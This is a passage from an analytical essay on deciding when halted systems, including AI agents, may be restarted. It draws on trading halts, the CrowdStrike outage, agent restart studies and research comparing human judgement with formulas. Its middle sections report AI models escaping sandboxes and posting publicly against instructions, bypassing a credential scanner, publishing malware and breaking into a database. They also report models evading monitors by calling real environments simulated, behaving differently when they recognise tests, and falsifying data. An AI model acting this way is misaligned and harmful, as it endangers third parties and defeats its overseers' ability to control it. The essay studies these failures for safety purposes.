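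A trading pause gives traders time to bring in orders, and it works if they do. It doesn't remove a fault the way an open recloser does by letting an arc die out. On 24 August 2015, many traders didn't bring in orders. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a study by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

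The halts were therefore concentrated in those 327 products, which averaged more than three each, so many were repeats. Buyers and sellers were scarce when trading resumed. According to the part of the SEC staff's note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the number of shares of exchange-traded products on offer near the going price was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, also attribute the pauses to a spike in trading while traders willing to take the other side withdrew. Those traders often did not return within the five minutes that a halt lasted.

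Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that about 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. The rule applied to recoveries as well as crashes, so many of the halts interrupted a recovery.

At the time, other exchanges could resume trading in a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not reopened it. The SEC ended this with *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017). Now a pause lasts until the main exchange has reopened the share, and nobody may trade it before a new price band is in place. There is an exception for technical breakdowns at the main exchange.

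The main exchange reopens trading in a share with an auction to find a single price that matches buyers with sellers. If that price falls outside set limits, the NYSE (New York Stock Exchange) and its sister exchanges extend the pause by five minutes and widen the limits. After the first ten minutes, they can reopen as soon as the auction succeeds. Under the new rule, reopening depends on evidence that the market can agree on a price, instead of on elapsed time as before. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeated pauses, but the order includes no measurement of whether it would.

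### Agents that start again

For an AI agent, automatic restart usually means abandoning an attempt that seems stuck and starting a new one. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out when this helps. For example, an agent that may call its model 30 times and has used 16 calls can use the other 14 to continue the current attempt, or to start again from the original files. If q is the chance that the current attempt succeeds if continued, and p is the chance that a new attempt succeeds with the same 14 calls, restarting is better when the restart gain, p − q, is positive.

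A monitor can do better than a single choice for every attempt, because it can restart only those that it expects to fail. Suppose it raises an alarm on a share t of the attempts that would fail, and on a share f of those that would succeed. Compared with always continuing, it then changes the success rate by

(1 − q) × t × p − q × f × (1 − p)

The first part counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart ruins.

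Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 50 would succeed if left alone and 50 would fail. The monitor flags 45 of the failing attempts and mistakenly flags 5 of the successful ones, so its accuracy is 90%. The agent restarts the 50 flagged attempts and lets the other 50 continue, of which 45 succeed. The total number of successes then depends on how many of the restarted attempts succeed.

| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds | Total successes with the monitor | Monitor's gain over always continuing | Restart gain, p − q |
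|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | −5 points | −50 points |
| 10% | 50 | 0 | −40 points |
| 50% | 70 | +20 points | 0 |
| 80% | 85 | +35 points | +30 points |

A monitor with the same accuracy can thus lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending on how often fresh attempts succeed. If the task is too hard for the agent, a fresh attempt fails as well, and each false alarm loses a success. Restarting breaks even when 10% of fresh attempts succeed, which equals the share of alarms that are false (5 of 50). If fresh attempts always failed, even a perfect monitor would add no successes, although it would save money by stopping runs early.

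Jain and Vedam chose these rates to illustrate the point and did not test a real monitor. Their experiments used a simpler rule that restarts any attempt that has not succeeded after a fixed number of calls. They collected 194 runs on 19 programming problems from SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. A separate program tested the agent's work after every action, so the results did not depend on the agent's own assessment of its progress.

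On the first seven problems, the model GPT-5.6 Luna solved 82.9% within 30 calls. Jain and Vedam replayed the recorded runs and estimated that a restart after 16 calls would have raised this to 85.1%. The entire gain came from one failed attempt at one problem. For a slower model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same rule would have cut success from 68.6% to 26.3%, because it found many of its solutions after the sixteenth call. Luna's gain also did not appear on new problems. Luna solved the easier ones before the cut-off and almost none of the harder ones at all, so a restart had little to improve.

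The analysis then compared restarting with continuing for each problem at several points in a run. Of the 103 comparisons with at least one attempt still running, none met the analysis's standard for showing that either choice was better. This doesn't mean that the two choices are equally good, because each model made only five attempts per problem. Under the method used, it would take 90 failures without a success to show that a success rate was below 10%. An operator who wants to base a restart rule on evidence may need far more runs than it has for any one task.

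Restarts looked useful after an explicit breakdown. On four hard problems, 17 of 20 longer attempts ended because the agent sent three badly formed commands in a row. Using the leftover calls for a new attempt raised estimated success from 5% to 9%, while cutting off attempts that were still working added nothing. The estimate rests on a single solved attempt, but it is consistent with the practice of restarting training jobs after an undisputed crash.

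A related experiment shows that restarts can eliminate an error without improving results. After three bad commands in a row, the agent got a fresh conversation but kept its edited files. The share of runs that ended with that error fell from 90% to zero, but the agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without restarts, and the average cost rose by 57%.

The formula also measures only whether the task succeeds. An agent that completes its task after copying bank details to a shared folder scores the same as one that completes it harmlessly. An operator could subtract a penalty for harm, but would then need to know how often a fresh attempt causes harm.

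### Saved work and permission to reuse it

A clean restart repeats work that may have been fine, so operators often prefer to resume from a saved state. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue that saving a state and deciding to continue from it should be separate steps. In their example, an agent editing a document saves an approved version, then saves a newer draft that fails a check. A tool then breaks, and a simple recovery program loads the newest save, which is the rejected draft.

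Zhang and Liu compared this program with one that loads the newest version its rules allow. In four scripted cases and 20 with real files and drafts written by a model, the simple program chose the rejected version every time. It restored that version perfectly and finished every task with an acceptable document, so anyone who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. They built the cases so that the newest version was always a forbidden one, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

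Saving an agent's work is still valuable. In another set of scripted tasks, when the eighth step failed, an agent that started over took 16 actions in total, while one that resumed from the step before took nine. Both recovery programs avoided the same number of actions, because the newest saved version in these tasks was also an approved one.

Restarting from a sound checkpoint can still be unsafe if the next action is risky. For example, if an agent lost its connection just after submitting a payment, a retry could pay twice. Zhang and Liu ran 36 tests in which the rules sometimes allowed an agent to continue and sometimes forbade it, either because an approval had expired or because an earlier action might already have taken effect. Their program made the required decision every time and carried it out, but they had given it the rules and the facts. A real operator would have to find out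 whether the payment went through, which may be the hardest part.

### The conditions for automatic restart

Successful automatic restarts usually deal with familiar kinds of fault. Utilities can automate reclosing because they have seen enough faults to know roughly how many are temporary. That knowledge is specific to a particular system. For example, the 16-call cut-off lowered one model's score by 42 points. A company facing a new kind of agent misbehaviour has no such record, and a rule borrowed from an older model may do harm.

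Automatic restart also needs a reliable sign that it worked. With a recloser, this sign comes almost at once, because a lasting fault makes the current surge again. But a restarted agent may behave perfectly until it meets the same obstacle. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, agents took about a day to reach the internet again, so a first hour without a repeat would have been little evidence that the rebuild had worked.

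Errors must also do little harm and be reversible. This condition can outweigh the others, since electric utilities turn off automatic reclosing of power lines in fire season even though they know the faults well and can measure the result. Limiting the number of attempts with a lockout doesn't solve the problem, because the first attempt can start a fire.

Where errors do little harm, a lockout after repeated failure can make up for a poor understanding of the fault, as it does in Huawei Cloud's unconditional mode. The restart must not erase the count of attempts. Zhang and Liu limit recovery to three attempts and store the count outside the state that the program restores, so loading an old checkpoint doesn't reset it to zero. Someone also has to find out when the limit has been reached or has failed to work, and the utilities with runaway reclosers did not.

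| Case | Familiar fault | Trustworthy signal | Cheap, reversible errors | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job after a hardware fault | Yes | Yes, for whether the job runs | Yes, with checkpoints | After three restarts |
| Recloser in ordinary weather | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, with some known failures |
| Recloser in high fire risk | Yes | Yes | No | May come too late |
| Paused share | Mostly | Better since 2017 | Only in part | No cap on repeated pauses |
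| Coding agent in a sealed workspace | Depends on model and task | Yes, with outside tests | Yes | Easy to add |
| Agent that harmed outside systems | Often not | Weak | No | May come too late |

When an exchange automatically restarts trading in a paused share, errors can be expensive for individuals. InvestmentNews describes an adviser whose orders to sell after a 15% fall went through only at a loss of about 30%. Exchanges still have good reason to automate restarts, because a person could hardly have judged more than a thousand halts in one day.

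The two agents in the table could run on the same model, so an operator doesn't need a single restart rule for each model. The operator could let a coding agent retry a failed test three times in a sealed copy of the files, with an outside program checking the result, but require a person's approval to restart the same agent if it tries to leave the copy.

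## What do fixed checks miss?

A halted system can meet every written condition for a restart and still be unsafe. No one may have anticipated the failure, or the check may measure a substitute for safety, such as whether each action is allowed rather than whether the whole job does harm. A check can also share a flaw with the system it tests, and a system can behave differently in a test than in use.

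### A faulty file that passed

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends the sensor small files describing new patterns to look for, and a program called the Content Validator checks each file before release. On 19 July 2024, a file that had passed this check made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

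CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of a new type of pattern, which listed 21 inputs, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. The validator checked each file against the definition, so it passed a file that used the 21st input. When sensors tried to read that missing input, they crashed, and Windows crashed with them. Running the validator again would have given the same result. To find the fault, CrowdStrike needed a check that did not depend on the faulty definition, such as loading the file into a real sensor.

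The company had tested the sensor too, but all 12 of its automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. The first files of this type that customers received also used wildcards there, and they worked without using the broken part either. TechTarget's earlier article *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's preliminary review, which lists "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and those successful releases among the reasons for sending out the July file.

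CrowdStrike added non-wildcard tests for every input and made the sensor confirm that an input exists before reading it. These changes deal with the known fault. The company also began to release new files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, which can catch faults that nobody has thought of. The July file crashed computers almost at once, so a small first group would probably have revealed the fault, but a fault that takes weeks to appear could pass through every stage.

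### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. Staff with limited, monitored access to the model saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its entry. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the escape. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

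In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then found a way past the scanner, and it wrote both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so. The scanner could only look for credentials, so it could not assess whether the model should have been fetching other systems' answers.

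OpenAI withdrew access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for the user to review, and it gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI restored limited access on the evidence of a test that replayed "a small set" of the internal cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no numbers. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, which had no effect only because it timed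 out. If OpenAI rated that case by its outcome, the rating may understate the risk.

A system that repeats the original failure in a replay is not ready. A clean replay is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the failure may just not have come up. OpenAI warns that the model does not always repeat the same action, partly because of randomness and partly because the company cannot reconstruct each environment perfectly. If an unrepaired model misbehaves in 20% of replays of a certain case, ten replays in a row will all be clean about 11% of the time. The operator therefore needs to know how often the old system fails in the replay before it can interpret a clean result from the new one. Replays also cover only failures that somebody noticed, however many the operator runs.

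On 20 July, OpenAI published its account and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it had begun restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its staff linked the company's agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Both findings may be accurate, because the first concerned the restored internal access and the break-in came from cyber evaluations. But nobody could have detected the problem in the evaluations from the clean record on internal access.

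### Incidents that Anthropic's tests did not anticipate

The incidents behind Anthropic's summer pause all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find hidden information. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a routine check for open connections might have prevented all of them.

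In the worst incident, the model Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The company had used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, but the search missed a set of relevant runs. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

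It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass for signs of internet use, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or roughly 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the earlier scan, but it would still miss harm that left no sign of internet use.

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release tests did not anticipate the incidents. The tests never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. They also gave little warning about a training decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual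 variation between runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

To see whether newer models would behave better, the company simulated the Mythos 5 scenario and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The true rates could be much lower, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Still, neither newer model would have met a restart condition of zero harmful runs.

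Replays also overturned one of Anthropic's early conclusions. In July the company took some comfort from an internal research model that had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real company. Anthropic later restarted the model many times from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original good behaviour may have been luck.

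### Which monitors would have worked

Anthropic ran several monitors over the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it |
| Cyber classifiers from the public model Fable 5 | Block it | Block it | Block it |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
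| Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% | Flags the incident |
| Same monitor without the reasoning | Flags about 50% | Not reported | Flags nothing |

Anthropic built the live monitors during its summer pause, so they succeeded here on cases their designers already knew. The cyber classifiers were older, but they react to the opening instructions, which ask for an attack. They would also halt legitimate cyber evaluations, so Anthropic does not use them there.

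Auto mode's results are more informative about unforeseen failures, because Anthropic had not designed auto mode for this one. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. It may have missed the third because it is instructed not to block ordinary capture-the-flag work, which this attack closely resembled.

The offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the worst incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. Like CrowdStrike's validator, the monitor relied on the assumption that was wrong. To test how well the evidence supported that assumption, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas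 during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have helped with Mythos 5, but the monitor would then have missed the internal research model's attack, which it flagged only because the model's reasoning described the harm. An operator could run the monitor both with and without access to the reasoning and treat an alarm from either version as a reason to stop, though this would cause more false alarms.

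### Behaviour in tests and in use

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, it can meet every condition for a restart and misbehave afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, and Astra still received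 about 57% fewer serious flags, but this filter misses tasks where a model suspected a test without writing that down.

A replay has to imitate the tools an agent uses, which is probably one clue that it is a replay. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real version of a task from a pair, the model wrongly chose the replay 42.6% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the replays were fairly convincing but distinguishable.

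Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, also examined Astra before its release. The model's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Ordinary chat is easier to replay than tool use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in replays as in real traffic. They used the replays to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after a model's release. When the frequency of a misbehaviour then changed by at least half, the forecasts usually got the direction right. They did so in 92%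 of the cases where a comparison was possible, against 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts.

The forecasts were less reliable about size. For one kind of cheating, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. If a restart condition had allowed up to five cases per 100,000, the model would have passed on its forecast, even though its real rate was about seven times the limit. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked.

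### How much a run of clean tests proves

Even a perfectly realistic test leaves some doubt, and for tests with no failures the amount is easy to calculate. If a system fails on any one trial with probability p, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

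The hypothetical wholesaler required a clean trial on ten invoices before restarting its agent. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a night.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a night at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (3/n is too rough here) | About 260 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten nights |

An agent that mishandles a quarter of its work could therefore still process ten invoices without an error. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that.

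The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten invoices run 30 times each, and the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the repeats add no information and the bound stays at 26%. The bound also assumes that the test recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, 300 clean trials put the bound at 2% rather than 1%. Finally, the system must stay the same throughout, so the count starts again from zero when engineers change the agent after a failed trial.

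The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials resemble real use. In Apollo's tests on a simulated research task, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. In 10,000 baseline runs, it falsified data 17 times, or 0.17%, about 11 times that bound. The difference came from the instructions. Similarly, CrowdStrike could have run its 12 test cases a million times without a crash.

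### The chance of a new type of incident

An operator deciding on a restart may also want to know whether the next incident will be of a type that its checks already cover. Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate such chances while breaking German codes in the Second World War, as Böhme recounts in *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all incidents

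Suppose an operator has logged 60 incidents with its agents.

| Type of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrote to a forbidden folder | 20 |
| Repeated a payment | 14 |
| Deleted a file it needed | 11 |
| Contacted an outside server | 6 |
| Nine other types | 1 each |

Nine types appear only once in the log of 60 incidents, so the estimate is 9/60, or 15%. This is reasonable because each of those nine incidents would have surprised someone who had seen the other 59. The remaining 51 incidents each share a type with at least one other in the log.

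The same count can give the risk per task. If those 60 incidents came from 12,000 tasks, the chance that the next task produces a new type of failure is about 9/12,000, or one in 1,333.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent, that the system and its use stay the same, and that staff notice every incident and sort them into types consistently. When there are few incidents, the sorting can greatly change the result. Anthropic's four incidents could count as one type, a model attacking real systems through an open connection, which would make the estimate 0%. They could also count as four types if sorted by how each attack unfolded, which would make it 100%. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so a one-in-six chance of a new type of incident could refer to something as minor as a misplaced file or as serious as a break-in.

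It also covers only the conditions that produced the data. Böhme's version estimates the risk only from errors within the range of inputs that a testing tool can generate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that never came up in the data, or came up too rarely to judge a system by its record in them.

An operator who is impatient to restart might recalculate the estimate after every test and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough. Testing will then tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the operator looks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. It still needs test tasks that match real use, or that differ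 from it in a known way the operator can correct for.

### Adding a check after every incident

Operators can add a check after each incident, as CrowdStrike and OpenAI did, so that the same failure should not get through again. A proof by Li and colleagues gives this approach some support. It shows that, under mild conditions, the chance of meeting an unseen failure never rises as testing continues, and eventually approaches zero. But the proof assumes one system and one unchanging pattern of use. AI companies replace their models every few months and give them longer tasks, so some of the old record no longer applies.

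Tests built from one incident have also been poor predictors of how models behave in other scenarios. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried out the attack. One of those models, Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of the capture-the-flag scenario. A company that added a simulation of its rival's incident to its own checks could therefore have passed Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox in a set of coding tasks, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

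Astra's results follow the same pattern. The model never attacked the decoys in the test that followed the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested Astra in simulated cyber exercises based on attacks that other models had made on real open-source projects. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the exercises might be simulated, so it could behave better on the real internet.

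Changes to the model itself seem to carry over to new situations somewhat better than tests do. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI wrote a test in which the model meets a barrier such as a refusal of access. Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that its newest models were less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence, although it had not been tracking that tendency when it trained them. Both results are improvements on failures that nobody had specifically targeted, but a model that tries to get round a barrier in almost one in five runs still needs other protection.

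Operators can also search for kinds of failure they have not yet identified. Williams and colleagues had an automated auditor look for new kinds of misbehaviour in replayed conversations. They report that, before GPT-5.1 was released, the auditor would have found a type of cheating that was new in that model. This is the most direct evidence that a check can find an unfamiliar failure, although the researchers already knew about the cheating when they ran the audit. They expected to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic. At that rate, a service producing ten million replies a day could have about 300 cases daily. The method also regenerates only the next reply in a conversation, so it would probably have missed a model that needed an hour of trying to get out of its sandbox.

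## Do people judge better than fixed rules?

Fixed checks miss faults that nobody anticipated. A person may notice some of these, but may also see faults that aren't there or approve whatever the checks have passed. Most of the evidence on how often people do each comes from medicine, courts and hiring, where researchers have compared large numbers of human decisions with the results of a formula.

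### Clinical and statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two methods of prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. An expert using the clinical method weighs the facts about a patient or prisoner in her head, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. In the statistical, or mechanical, method, a formula or table combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same prediction. Fixed criteria for restarting an AI system are mechanical in this sense.

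Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of human judgement with fixed rules back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

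In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new students' college grades after interviewing each student and reading their personality scores, aptitude tests and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted the women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and the men's grades more accurately.

By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas, and in all of them the formula was at least as accurate. Grove, Zald and colleagues later collected 136 studies and published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl count one side as better if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The 2000 paper puts the formulas'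 average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%.

If anything, these comparisons gave the experts an advantage, because in most studies they had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. Training and experience made little difference. The eight studies in which experts did better had no field or profession in common, so they don't show that people are reliably better at any particular kind of problem.

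But almost half the studies were ties, in which the formula's main advantages were consistency and low cost. Grove and his colleagues also left out studies in which clinicians could decline to predict hard cases but the formula had to predict every case. A fair comparison required this, but someone deciding on a restart can decline, by leaving the system halted and asking for another test. The 136 studies provide little evidence about how well people use that option.

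People may be better at observing facts than at combining them. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, psychiatric staff rated patients on 30 characteristics, many of them vague and impressionistic. A scale that added up the ratings with preset weights correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the staff's own forecasts were right for 52% of them.

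### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to calculate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because nobody in the data had one. The wholesaler's manager was in the same position when she remembered that an outside auditor could open the shared folder.

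A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula. Anyone can verify it, its effect on walking is nearly certain, and the prediction doesn't rest on a disputed theory. A feeling that the professor has seemed tired lately has none of these advantages, though the person who has it may find it just as persuasive. In a 1989 review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

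An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 decisions, and ten of the cases contain a real broken leg that makes its answer wrong. In the other 990, it is right 80% of the time. A reviewer spots nine of the ten broken legs, but she also sees false exceptions in 5% of the ordinary cases. She reverses the formula's answer in those roughly 50 cases, which spoils 40 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones by luck. In total, she corrects 19 decisions and spoils 40. To do more good than harm, she would have to see false exceptions in fewer than about 1.5% of ordinary cases.

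### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating but still hire whom they liked. The researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

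The test contained useful information. After a company began using it at a location, new workers there stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers with the test available. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, and adjusted for the mix of applicants. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

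Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. Some of the passed-over applicants later got a job at the same place, so they can be compared more directly with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than those rated red, but only about 4% longer than those rated yellow, and the 4% estimate is imprecise.

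The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every vacancy, where this is less likely to happen. They also checked whether managers were choosing faster workers who might leave sooner, and found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the companies that measured it.

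Some of the exceptions may still have been right. In the researchers' model, managers overrule the test more often when they have better information, but also when they are biased or wrong. The data show that bias and error outweigh the better information. The researchers also warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in complex, skilled work. Deciding whether to restart an AI system is closer to that kind of work than to hiring for a call centre.

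### Judges who overruled a risk score

Some judges do make better decisions than an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, then recommends release or detention, which the judge can overrule. The law allows judges to consider only the risk of such misconduct, so there is a clear standard for evaluating their decisions.

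The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill from caution, so a judge who reduces misconduct only by detaining more people is not counted as more skilled.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore compare misconduct under strict and lenient judges, among defendants with scores below a given cut-off, and extrapolate to what would happen if all those defendants were released. The findings were similar across several extrapolation methods and definitions of misconduct.

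On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to overrule.

These skilled judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to the others in age, politics and years of experience, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

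The less skilled judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. Angelova and colleagues detected no change in misconduct at a given release rate, so the extra caution did not reflect better judgement. A restart decision always follows an incident, often a dramatic one, and the people deciding may have spent days reading about it. They could well keep a system halted even if it had little to do with the incident.

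In both field studies, people could overrule the formula in either direction. The studies are stronger evidence against letting a manager restart a system that has failed a criterion than against letting her refuse to restart one that has passed, since a refusal can only add delay. But if her refusals are no better than random, the delay prevents few incidents.

### When intuition deserves trust

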